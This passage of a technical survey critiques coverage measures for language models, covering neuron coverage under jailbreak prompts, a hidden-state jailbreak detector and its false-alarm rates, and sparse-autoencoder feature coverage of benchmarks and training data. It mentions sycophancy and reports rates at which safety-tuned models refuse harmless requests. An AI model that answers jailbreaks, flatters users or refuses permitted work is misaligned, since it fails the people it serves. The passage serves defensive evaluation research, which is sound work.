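Here C is the coverage of each suite, and RCG is relative coverage growth. On Llama-2's attention layers, jailbreak prompts raised NC by 18.87% and paraphrases by 3.20%, so RCG is 15.67%. The gaps reported earlier between attention and feed-forward layers are measured in RCG.

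The blocks with high RCG for NC varied by model: blocks 1 to 8 of 12 in OPT-125M, 5 to 21 of 32 in Llama-2, 23 to 33 of 36 in Pythia, and 5 to 30 of 46 in Gemma. RCG for TKNC differed little between blocks and was slightly higher in the early ones.

Zhou and colleagues also had each model generate ten tokens and measured coverage after each one. They thought the harmful part of an answer might matter most, because a harmful reply often opens with harmless words. However, as the models generated more tokens, RCG fell clearly on the three larger ones and didn't noticeably rise on OPT-125M, so the last token of the prompt was the best place to measure. Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger models write more varied text, which hides the difference between suites.

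The difference in coverage between normal questions and jailbreak prompts is largest before the answer starts and shrinks while the model writes it, so coverage seems to respond to the prompt. This is awkward for anyone who wants coverage to track failures, because the failure here is a harmful answer.

The choice of models supports the same reading. OPT-125M and Pythia-12B are not chat models and have little or no safety training for a jailbreak prompt to bypass, yet adding jailbreak prompts raised NC on Pythia's attention layers by 24.07%, the largest rise of the four. Zhou and colleagues labelled prompts by source dataset and describe no check that each attack worked. Llama-2 refuses many attacks, so its scores don't show how many of the 500 prompts produced a failure.

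### The detector

Zhou and colleagues used the difference between normal and jailbreak prompts to detect attacks. For each prompt, they counted the activated neurons in the attention layer of every block, which gives 12 numbers for OPT-125M and 32 for Llama-2. They then trained a small neural network on those counts to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, using 2,500 prompts of each kind. The network can label a prompt once the model has processed it, before the model writes an answer.

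The first version of the paper reports an average accuracy of 96.33% on 1,000 held-out prompts. The revised version reports an average of 93.61%. The first version also reports tests of the detector on two kinds of prompt that were missing from its training data.

| Prompts | OPT-125M | Llama-2 | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ordinary questions and attacks | 94.9% | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| Harmless questions from TruthfulQA | 94.1% | 91.2% | 87.0% |
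| Harmful requests with GCG strings | 92.0% | 84.5% | 82.5% |

The last two rows are better evidence than the result on the 500 held-out attacks, which probably share templates with the training attacks. GCG strings look nothing like those templates, and the detector still caught most of them. A filter that flags improbable wording caught 81.5% of the GCG prompts on Llama-2, but on average only 7.9% of the template attacks. PARDEN, a defence that asks the model to repeat its own answer, caught up to 89.5% of the GCG prompts on Llama-2, but in that setting it also flagged 45% of ordinary questions.

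A 9% error rate on harmless questions would be a serious problem in practice. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack and the Llama-2 detector performed as it did on the two unfamiliar sets, then out of 100,000 prompts it would catch about 85 of the 100 attacks and flag about 8,800 harmless prompts. Roughly one flagged prompt in 100 would be an attack.

Later studies agree that attacks detectably change a model's internal states, but disagree about how much a detector can rely on those changes. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) separated jailbreak prompts from harmless ones in several families of models, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on whole hidden states to recognise harmful requests. They were over 98% accurate on familiar data, but accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar data. With Llama-3.1-8B,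 one classifier went from 99.5% to 41.7% on AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues then found that the classifiers had learned the phrasing of requests in harmful datasets. A simple method that only counts words and short phrases was nearly as accurate on familiar data, usually above 95%. When they replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread, the classifiers still labeled most of the requests harmful. Rephrasing the same harmless requests brought accuracy back to between 83% and 100%.

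Wang and colleagues worked with plain harmful requests and didn't test a classifier that uses neuron counts. The detector from Zhou and colleagues held up much better on unfamiliar attacks than theirs did, but it has the same design weakness, since all its ordinary training questions come from one dataset and all its attacks from another. The first version doesn't include a comparison with word counts, which would show whether the neurons add anything.

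The harder cases are harmless prompts that look strange. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) examined JailDAM, a detector for models that accept images. JailDAM learns what harmless inputs look like and flags any input it reconstructs badly. Its training data contained no medical images, and their scores overlapped almost completely with those of malicious inputs. Recent evaluations test such cases more strictly. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses 12 families of attack, real user prompts from two collections, and a set of deliberately difficult harmless prompts. For one family, it also builds 850 attacks on different requests, because the released attacks all repeat a single request with different endings.

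### Why a detector is not a grade for a suite

Zhou and colleagues tested directly whether a detector usually labels individual prompts correctly. For coverage scores, which are computed over a whole suite, they showed only that mixing attacks into ordinary questions raises some scores. They didn't count the failures in any suite, so their results don't show whether suites with higher scores find more failures, which is what would make the scores useful for grading.

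A test suite can have higher neuron coverage (NC) without containing more jailbreak prompts that work. On Llama-2, adding 500 jailbreak prompts raised NC on the attention layers from 0.51 to about 0.61. The measurement uses the model's state at the last prompt token and includes no answers, so the same states would give the same score whether the model answered all 500 prompts or refused them all. Of two suites made entirely of jailbreak prompts, one could also have higher coverage because it uses more writing styles, even if the other contains more prompts that work.

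The rise also depends on what the suite already contains. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a different coverage score for safety tests, reports that when the starting suite consists of harmful requests, harmless prompts raise the average of five neuron criteria more than successful jailbreak prompts do. Neuron coverage therefore rises more when the added prompts differ from those already in the suite, as the jailbreak prompts did in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues.

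*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), which studies image classifiers, has a better design for the missing test. It builds 200 suites of 1,000 images each and correlates the suites' coverage with their share of adversarial images. For sign-sign coverage, the rank correlation was −0.54, so suites with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage. For chat models, a tester could fix the number of prompts, vary the share that actually produce harmful answers, and keep the writing style of the prompts similar. The 2024 study includes no experiment like this.

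Even a positive result would concern attacks rather than everyday mistakes. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites a reason the two may differ: adversarial inputs are spread throughout the space that coverage criteria divide up, while ordinary mistakes are sparse and so harder to find with those criteria.

The revised paper applies coverage to two more tasks. One is prioritisation, where coverage levels help to move high-risk prompts forward and remove redundant ones. Paraphrases lowered NC and TKNC in the main experiment, so it is reasonable to use coverage to remove redundant prompts. The case for using it to find high-risk prompts is weaker. In a pool that mixes attacks with ordinary questions, an ordering can do well just by putting the attacks first, and a tester who collected the attacks already knows which they are. Knowing which attacks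 will succeed would be more useful, and that requires comparing attacks with each other. Li and colleagues left TKNC, one of the two recommended criteria, out of their 2026 comparison of ranking methods, noting that earlier studies had found limited correlation between this family of criteria and faults.

The other task is generation, in which coverage guides the refinement of jailbreak prompts to uncover new weaknesses.

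## Competency Gaps: counting sparse-autoencoder features to find what benchmarks miss

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage by counting sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. These features usually come with short English descriptions, so a tester can read which topics a set of tests leaves out. Neuron coverage rises when a tester adds unusual prompts, but a list of newly covered neurons doesn't show what made those prompts unusual. The paper's method, Competency Gaps, also scores how well the model answers the questions that activate each feature.

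### Why a single neuron is a poor unit

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. One Korean sentence could cover this neuron, so a test suite containing that sentence would get the same score for the neuron whether or not it included any citations.

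The usual explanation is a hypothesis called superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if only a few concepts occur at a time and each has its own direction in the space of neuron outputs, and so its own combination of neurons.

Training can also produce neurons with several meanings even without superposition. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a model has one on-off neuron and sees four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Minimising the loss therefore leads to the neuron with two meanings.

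### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on hidden states recorded from a finished model, whose own weights stay fixed. For each hidden state x, the first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

The weights eᵢ and the offset aᵢ come from training. Because of the ReLU, a feature is either off (zero) or active with some strength. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions dᵢ of the active features:

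x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

There are usually many more features than numbers in x. The training loss therefore penalises activity as well as errors:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖ in the second term, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Shu, Wu and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that a higher λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstructed state less accurate. The penalty also makes the remaining activations too small, so some newer designs drop it and keep only the k largest activations for each token.

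Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any token. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Up to 35% of the variance may therefore lie outside the features, where counting features would miss it.

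About 65% of the 34 million features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning they never activated over 10 million tokens. If a tester measured coverage as a share of all 34 million, even a very large test suite would probably cover less than 40%.

### Naming a feature

One of the 34 million features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, and Anthropic reports that it also responds to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It activates more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions.

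People can't describe thousands or millions of features by hand, so a language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short label. To check the description of the bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating passages matched it. Passages with strong activations matched well.

The label is much less reliable for weak activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is irrelevant to the bridge most of the time it is active. If a tester counted any activation as coverage, a remark about another monument could cover this feature. Competency Gaps reduces the problem by summing activation strengths, so weak activations count for less.

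### Scoring benchmarks and models

For each feature c and benchmark question i, Bohacek and colleagues add up the feature's activations over the question's tokens and divide by the number of tokens, nᵢ:

s(c, i) = (1 / nᵢ) · Σ (activation of c on each token of i)

Dividing by length stops long questions from dominating. The coverage of feature c in benchmark b is its total compared with that of the average feature:

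cover(b, c) = Σᵢ s(c, i) / (average of the same sum over all features)

A value of 2 means the benchmark activates the feature twice as much as the average feature. The coverage for a set of benchmarks is the mean of their individual values, so a small benchmark counts as much as a large one, and a benchmark that never activates the feature contributes zero.

The model's score on a feature is a weighted average of its marks:

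score(b, c) = Σᵢ markᵢ · s(c, i) / Σᵢ s(c, i)

The benchmark's own scoring rule gives a mark between 0 and 1, so a failure here is usually a wrong answer. Questions count for more when they activate the feature more strongly. The overall score is the mean over the benchmarks in which the feature is active at all.

Bohacek and colleagues call a feature missing if its coverage is below a small cut-off, and a model gap if the model's score for it is below the same cut-off. The printed cut-off is e⁻⁵, about 0.0067, although they may have meant 0.00001. Among features that aren't missing, they call the 10% with the lowest coverage "underrepresented" and the 10% with the highest "overrepresented". Any set of benchmarks, however good, will therefore have about 10% of these features underrepresented.

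### Five features and two benchmarks

In this made-up example, a maths benchmark has questions M1 to M3 and a benchmark about social situations has questions S1 to S3. The model gets M3 and S3 wrong. The middle columns show each feature's activation divided by the length of the question.

| Feature | M1 | M2 | M3 (wrong) | S1 | S2 | S3 (wrong) | Coverage | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
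| Addition | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.875 |
| Clock times | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Family | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Polite refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Palindromes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The maths activations add up to 10, an average of 2 per feature. Addition's total is 8, so its coverage there is 8 / 2 = 4. It never activates on the social benchmark, so its overall coverage is 2. Addition's score is (4 + 3) / 8, because the model answered M1 and M2 correctly.

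Palindromes is a benchmark gap because no question activates it, so the model has no score on it. Clock times and polite refusal are model gaps, but the model may have got M3 and S3 wrong for reasons unrelated to clocks. Polite refusal is a gap because of S3 alone. If S3 is about how a host should answer a rude guest, the model can choose the wrong option without having to refuse anything itself.

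Coverage here depends on the mix of questions, so ten copies of every question would leave all the scores unchanged. The measure therefore avoids the suite-size effect of the older neuron criteria. However, adding palindrome questions with a total activation of 10 to the maths benchmark raises the average from 2 to 4 and lowers the coverage of addition from 4 to 2, although all the addition questions are still there.

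### What the benchmarks missed

The first version of the paper covered two models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct. It used autoencoders that other groups had already trained, with about 65,536 features at layer 19 for Llama and 16,384 at layer 20 for Gemma. A 2026 revision added DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. For Qwen, Bohacek and colleagues used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input.

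The main set of ten benchmarks covered factual accuracy (Natural Questions, Vectara), maths (GSM8K, MATH), reasoning (AGI Eval, LogicBench, Social IQA, WinoGrande) and social bias (BBQ, CrowS-Pairs). On Llama, 314 features were missing from all ten. Bohacek and colleagues call this 1%, but it is 0.7% of the 45,199 features that the analysis appears to have used, judging by the paper's other figures.

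The missing features include "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Features about the AI itself were also common among those with the lowest coverage. This is a plausible gap in the benchmarks, but the scoring method probably exaggerates it, because the formula uses the tokens of the question and an assistant explains its limits in its answer. Bohacek and colleagues included the answers when they analysed conversations from LMSYS Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. A feature about rejecting inappropriate requests still had some of the lowest coverage, so part of the gap seems to be real.

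A few features had very high coverage. One marks the start of a new conversation or topic, which probably happens in nearly every benchmark question. Another is labelled as English Premier League football, which is odd for a set dominated by maths, logic and exam questions. One benchmark with a lot of sports news could have caused this, or the label could be wrong. The formula also doesn't adjust for how active a feature is on ordinary text, so a feature that is active almost everywhere will look well tested.

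Each benchmark except Vectara missed at least 30% of the features. A gap is not necessarily a defect, since a school maths benchmark doesn't need to cover football. Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge which features could plausibly affect performance on each benchmark. For Llama, the share of features judged relevant ranged from 4.9% for WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to, to 34.5% for Vectara.

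"Competency Gaps" also used a language model to pick out the missing features that a benchmark should contain. Its choices for AGI Eval, a collection of exam questions, included "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". This phrase might describe a style of writing, since a question can require someone to assess evidence without mentioning that need.

The best evidence for benchmark gaps comes from two cases that people can check without the model. On SWE-Bench, a benchmark of repairs to Python software, features for compilation and computer security had some of the lowest coverage, and none of its 12 software projects is a compiler or a security tool. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Bohacek and colleagues looked for pairs of features with little coverage. One pair, "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict", suggested the Cuban Missile Crisis, and another suggested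 the Arab Spring. A keyword search and manual review confirmed that MMLU has no questions about either.

The MMLU result is less impressive than it looks. Judging by the feature numbers, Qwen's dictionary has at least 159,487 features, which form more than 12 billion pairs, and a person had to recognise the interesting pairs. Any benchmark leaves out most historical events. The feature labelled "History articles" also had some of the lowest coverage on MMLU, although MMLU includes several history exams, so the label probably describes a kind of text rather than a subject.

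### Where the models scored badly

Llama scored best on features for coding, data handling and friendly helpfulness. It scored worst on features such as polite rejection, professional boundaries, dates and cooking times, palindromes, and the addition sign. Bohacek and colleagues interpret the contrast between helpfulness and refusal as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, which earlier studies had found in language models.

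The scores don't support this reading. None of the ten benchmarks tests whether a model declines inappropriate requests. A low score on a feature for polite rejection means the model gave wrong answers to questions in which the feature was active, as in the made-up S3. Those questions might have been about stereotypes, or just difficult. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a feature can have a low score because it is active on the hardest questions, which they call the "hard-question confound".

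Features can also score low by chance. If a model gets half of its answers wrong, a feature active in only three equally weighted questions has a one-in-eight chance of scoring exactly zero. With 45,199 features, this could happen many times. For three of the models in the revision, Bohacek and colleagues therefore listed only features active in at least five benchmarks and 50 questions. On Qwen, "Time-related words" was still among the lowest-scoring features. This supports the finding on Llama, but both models answered the same benchmarks, so the same hard questions could explain both results.

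The method works from answers that the benchmark has already marked, so it can't find failures beyond those. It can only suggest something that the wrong answers have in common. Bohacek and colleagues claim to have found one kind of weakness, appeals to intuition, that earlier studies had missed. They show a question from LogicBench and another from WinoGrande that Llama got wrong while a feature for intuitive understanding was active, but two wrong answers can't show that intuition caused the errors.

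### Stable scores and recovered weaknesses

Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the questions. For Llama, the standard deviation was 0.014 for the model's scores and 0.025 for coverage. The scores therefore depend little on which questions are included, but this stability doesn't rule out a consistently misleading score.

In another check, Competency Gaps removed the 100 questions most closely tied to Llama's best features, and the median model score fell by 0.6%. Removing those tied to its worst features raised the score by 1.3%. Both changes are mostly arithmetic, since removing right answers lowers an average and removing wrong ones raises it.

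Analysing the same benchmarks with Gemma's autoencoder gave a similar distribution of scores and some similar themes. The individual features matched only loosely, which is unsurprising because even two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features.

Bohacek and colleagues also compared the method with two existing tools for finding weaknesses, AutoDetect and garak. AutoDetect uses three language-model agents to write questions, adapt them to the model's mistakes and mark the answers. It has 116 categories, such as scientific notation and derivatives. Garak tests for security and safety problems, and they used 11 of its 33 categories. A language model matched each category with a group of features. In the paper's examples, a category counted as a gap even when only some of its features were gaps.

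| Tool and model | Categories | Gaps according to the tool | Of these, also gaps in Competency Gaps | All gaps in Competency Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect, Llama | 116 | 43 | 42 | 115 |
| AutoDetect, Gemma | 116 | 43 | 43 | 116 |
| garak, Llama | 11 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| garak, Gemma | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

Bohacek and colleagues present the recovery of 98% to 100% of the known gaps as a success, but recovering known weaknesses is evidence only if the method also leaves some categories unlabelled. For Gemma, Competency Gaps labelled every category in both tools as a weakness, so it was bound to recover all the known ones. For Llama, it labelled all 73 categories in which AutoDetect had found no weakness, and the only category it left out was one that AutoDetect had found to be a weakness.

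The number of model gaps explains why this happened. The paper reports more than 8,000 further gaps for Llama and more than 10,000 for Gemma outside these tools' categories. Gemma's gaps make up over 60% of its features. If that share is right, five features chosen at random would include at least one gap about 99% of the time. Under the printed definition, it would also mean that Gemma scored almost zero on more than half of its features, which seems unlikely even for a small model, so the comparison may have used a looser cut-off.

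### Controls that could separate new weaknesses from hard questions

The paper directly tests one model gap. Qwen had a low score on a feature labelled "Foreign languages, names". Bohacek and colleagues wrote a logic puzzle with two characters and ran it ten times with the characters unnamed and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. Qwen answered correctly in 80% of the runs without names and 30% of the runs with them.

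Changing one detail and keeping the rest of the question is a good way to control for difficulty. But eight correct answers against three is weak evidence (two-sided p of about 0.07 on Fisher's exact test), and all 20 runs used a single puzzle. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of foreign names from the effect of names in general. A third version with characters called Tom and Peter would have done so, and a few hundred different puzzles would show whether the result holds beyond this one.

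Testing thousands of features this way would take a lot of work, so a tester needs to screen them first. The tester can repeatedly shuffle the model's marks among the questions within each benchmark and recompute every score to see how many features would score near zero by luck. The tester can also compare each feature's score with the model's marks on other questions of equal difficulty, measured by the share of other models that answer wrongly. A low score on a feature for cooking times would suggest a weakness specific to Llama only if Llama did worse on those questions than other models of similar ability. If they all did equally badly, they might still share a weakness, and the tester would have to edit the questions to find out.

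The surviving gaps should then predict failures on new questions. A tester could write questions for the low-scoring features and for an equal number of features with average scores, keep the two sets similar in length and subject, and count the wrong answers in each.

The comparison should also include a method that doesn't look inside the model. EvalTree groups benchmark questions by the skills they require and looks for groups with low accuracy. Bohacek and colleagues ran it on MATH, where it identified 71 weaknesses in Llama, such as manipulating sequences and series. They compared its descriptions of weaknesses with the feature descriptions, but did not test which predicts more failures on new questions.

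## Qwen-Scope and feature-guided data: what a count of features measures

*Competency Gaps* measures how strongly a benchmark activates each feature. A simpler score is the number of different features that a benchmark activates at all. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses this count to estimate how repetitive a benchmark is without marking any model's answers. The team has released sparse autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen language models, each with about 32,000 to 128,000 features.

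### The curve of new features

These autoencoders keep only the 50 or 100 largest activations on each token. The team records which features are active on the last token of each question, so one question can cover at most 50 or 100 features. Let F(D) be the set of features that at least one question in benchmark D activates. The team then takes random subsets S of n questions and computes the average share of those features that a subset covers:

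cₙ = average of |F(S)| / |F(D)|

If this curve rises quickly, later questions mostly activate features that earlier ones have already covered. The team sums the curve over all N questions and divides by the number of features:

feature redundancy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / |F(D)|

The division is needed because the curve shows only shares. Two benchmarks of equal size can have identical curves even if one activates 1,000 features and the other 2,000. The division gives the second benchmark half the redundancy score of the first.

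### Agreement with model rankings

The team checked this score against one that takes more compute, which measures how closely small random subsets of a benchmark match the whole benchmark's ranking of models. The match is measured with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Ten models form 45 pairs, so a subset that keeps 36 of them in order has a tau of 0.6. The team averaged tau over random subsets of each size, then over all sizes. A high average means that a few questions are enough to rank the models.

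Across 17 benchmarks, the two redundancy scores had a rank correlation of about 0.85. The models were 26 checkpoints (versions saved during training) that differed in amount of training and data mixture. The Qwen Team claims only that feature redundancy is a reasonable substitute for the score that takes more compute. The team did not test whether a small subset chosen to cover as many features as possible ranks models correctly.

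Benchmark size probably accounts for some of the correlation. Copying every question would raise both redundancy scores, because the copies would add no features and no information about the models. But size can't explain all of it, since GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, is more redundant on both measures than MMLU-Redux, with 3,000, and SuperGPQA has relatively low redundancy despite its 26,529 questions. The team doesn't report a correlation for size alone, which would show how much the features add.

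A test set can also preserve the ranking and still miss failures. A question that all 26 checkpoints get wrong has no effect on their order, so a tester could delete every such question, keep tau at 1, and lose all the failures the models share.

The same problem affects the team's advice on combining benchmarks. MATH activates 63% of the features that GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. The team concludes that a suite containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K. But by these figures, MATH activates about six times as many features as GSM8K, and a set that large would contain many of GSM8K's features even if the two benchmarks had little in common. Dropping GSM8K would also remove the tests for the 37% of its features that MATH doesn't activate.

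Better evidence comes from 28 pairs of benchmarks. Feature overlap had a correlation of 0.68 with how similarly the two benchmarks in a pair scored the models, and 0.76 after the team used MMLU scores to adjust for general ability. Feature overlap therefore gives some indication of which benchmarks measure similar abilities.

### Training data for missing features

A count of features can also show what to add to a dataset. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, generated training examples to activate features that a dataset had missed. (This is a different Li from the one who combined uncertainty with distance to rank inputs.)

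They start with a large collection of text relevant to the task, called the anchor set. A language model, GPT-4o mini, judges which features are relevant. A feature counts as active on a text if its highest activation on any token exceeds a threshold δ. Let A be the relevant features that the anchor set activates, and G those that the generated data activate:

feature activation coverage = |G| / |A|

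missing features = those in A but not in G

In practice, they start with a small seed dataset and look for features in A that the seed data don't activate. A feature that the anchor set never activates can't count as missing, however important it is.

For each missing feature, a language model writes candidate texts from the feature's description. The program picks one text that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, then prompts the model to write more with both as examples. It keeps only texts that pass the threshold. For instance, one feature activated on questions about robbing banks and houses, and the model wrote a new question about stealing from a rich neighbour.

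Li and colleagues then trained models on the new data and compared them with models trained on data from seven other generation methods.

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Best of seven rivals | Feature-guided data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic text | area under precision-recall curve | 39.0% | 58.8% | 62.6% |
| Predicting which answer people prefer | accuracy | 62.9% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Following instructions | win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 1.8% | 11.1% | 21.3% |

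The method also did best at steering two kinds of behaviour. For instruction following, Li and colleagues report that 2,000 generated examples did about as well as 300,000 from Magpie, a rival method.

The toxicity result depends heavily on the settings. In two later experiments with the same model and the same 39.0% baseline, feature-guided data reached only 49.1%, lower than six of the seven alternatives in the main comparison. Generating more examples per feature and choosing a better threshold both raised the score, so such differences could explain the lower result.

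On toxicity detection, feature activation coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained model's score. Covering more features usually takes more examples, so Li and colleagues also fixed the total at 200 examples and varied the share of missing features those examples covered, from 30% to 100%. The score rose at every step, which is good evidence that covering more relevant features, rather than having more examples, helped the model learn.

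It is less clear that the autoencoder was needed to produce the training data. Each feature gave the generator a new topic, such as theft or cheating in exams. A language model could also list 200 kinds of toxic request without looking inside the network, and the fixed-size experiment doesn't include that baseline.

The Qwen Team ran a closer control in its own safety experiment on Qwen3-8B. It took 4,000 real safety examples and added either 4,000 generated from missing features or 4,000 generated from general safety prompts. The feature-guided data covered 99.74% of the target features, as expected, because the program kept only examples that activated their target. The results for the trained models were more mixed.

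| Safety data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 general | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 feature-guided | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

Accuracy is 100% minus the average of two error rates, for unnecessary refusals and for answers to harmful requests. Feature-guided data raised accuracy by 5.75 points over general data, entirely by reducing unnecessary refusals. The model also answered more harmful requests, so the general data, which had lower coverage, is better if only harmful answers count as failures.

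### The same four questions with two autoencoders

A count of features depends on the dictionary the autoencoder learned. In this made-up example, a tester scores four questions with a narrow autoencoder of 20 features and a wide one of 80. Both keep three features per question. The first two questions are shortened versions of a pair the Qwen Team uses to illustrate redundancy.

| Question | Narrow autoencoder | Wide autoencoder |
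|---|---|---|
| What percent of Gina's socks are red? | percentages, textiles, colours | shares of a group, socks, red |
| What percent of Candy's thread is blue? | percentages, textiles, colours | shares of a group, sewing, blue |
| What is 8% tax on a $40 coat? | percentages, textiles, money | tax, coats, dollar amounts |
| What is 5% interest on a $400 loan? | percentages, money, banking | interest, loans, dollar amounts |
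| **Features covered** | 5 | 10 |
| **Share of dictionary** | 25% | 12.5% |
| **Feature redundancy** | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The wide autoencoder doubles the count and halves the percentage, although the questions and the model haven't changed. It would also change the tester's decision about the thread question. After the sock question, the thread question adds no features with the narrow autoencoder and looks like a duplicate, but it adds two with the wide one and looks worth keeping.

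*Qwen-Scope* includes two autoencoders for each layer of two large models, which a tester could use for this comparison on real benchmarks. One has about 32,000 features and keeps 50 per token, and the other has about 128,000 and keeps 100. On a suite of 100 questions, measured at the last token, the smaller autoencoder can cover at most 5,000 features, about 15% of its dictionary, and the larger can cover at most 10,000, about 8%. Because the two differ in both width and the number of features kept per token, comparing them couldn't isolate the effect of width. Rankings of benchmarks may be more stable than the totals, but *Qwen-Scope* doesn't name the layer or width behind its correlation of 0.85 or report whether the result holds at other layers and widths.

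The count also depends on the rule for treating a feature as active, which varies even within *Qwen-Scope*. For benchmarks, a feature has to be active on the last token, but for safety data any token is enough, which favours long prompts. Li and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 4 and found fewer missing features as the threshold rose, because a stricter threshold also removes weak activations from the anchor set. At 4, too few missing features remained to generate useful data.

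The choice of model also changes the list of missing features. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on data generated from Llama-3.1-8B's features, it did 1.6 to 5.1 points better on toxicity than when they trained it on data from its own features. They take this as a sign that the two models share many features. The result also means a model's own autoencoder isn't necessarily the best guide to what that model needs to learn.

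### Features that miss their own subject

Wider autoencoders have more specific features, which should help a tester find narrow gaps, but these features are also less reliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 passages that activated a feature, asked a language model to write ten similar ones, and measured the share that also activated it, which they call the feature's sensitivity. On autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with about a million.

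Flaws in the generated passages probably don't explain why some failed to activate a feature. People who didn't know where each passage came from judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of real examples. In a separate test on smaller autoencoders, average sensitivity also fell as width increased for all seven designs.

An average sensitivity of 0.86 has little effect on a coverage score if the suite has several questions on each subject. If each question has an independent 86% chance of activating the feature, two questions will both fail to activate it only 2% of the time. But Tian and colleagues found 23 features with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less among 1,347 features from a wide autoencoder, all with descriptions that scored well in an automatic check. At 0.2, five questions on the right subject would all fail to activate the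 feature about a third of the time, and the tester would report a gap that the suite doesn't have.

Absorption is one known reason a feature can stay inactive when its concept is present. A general feature for mathematics may stay off when a more specific feature for algebra is active, because training rewards the autoencoder for using fewer features. A test suite full of algebra could then leave the mathematics feature uncovered. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent.

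A feature can fail to activate on examples of the concept in its label, and it can activate on unrelated text. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated Anthropic's work on interpretable features with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. A feature at layer 18 responds to coffee in English, German and Japanese, but not to "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". Another at layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", also activates on "coffin", and a feature labelled as exposure to hazards also responded to camera exposure. A question that mentions a coffin could therefore count as covering coffee at layer 29, while a question about ristretto might not count at layer 18.

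Ronge and colleagues also found features that matched their labels well, including ones for grief and for making lists. They chose examples by hand and don't claim to have measured how common the errors are.

### Concepts with no feature to count

Tian and colleagues left out rare features because they couldn't collect enough examples, and they also removed features that needed longer contexts. These two steps excluded 51% of features at the smaller width and 79% at a width of one million, so the sensitivity of most features in the widest autoencoders is unknown.

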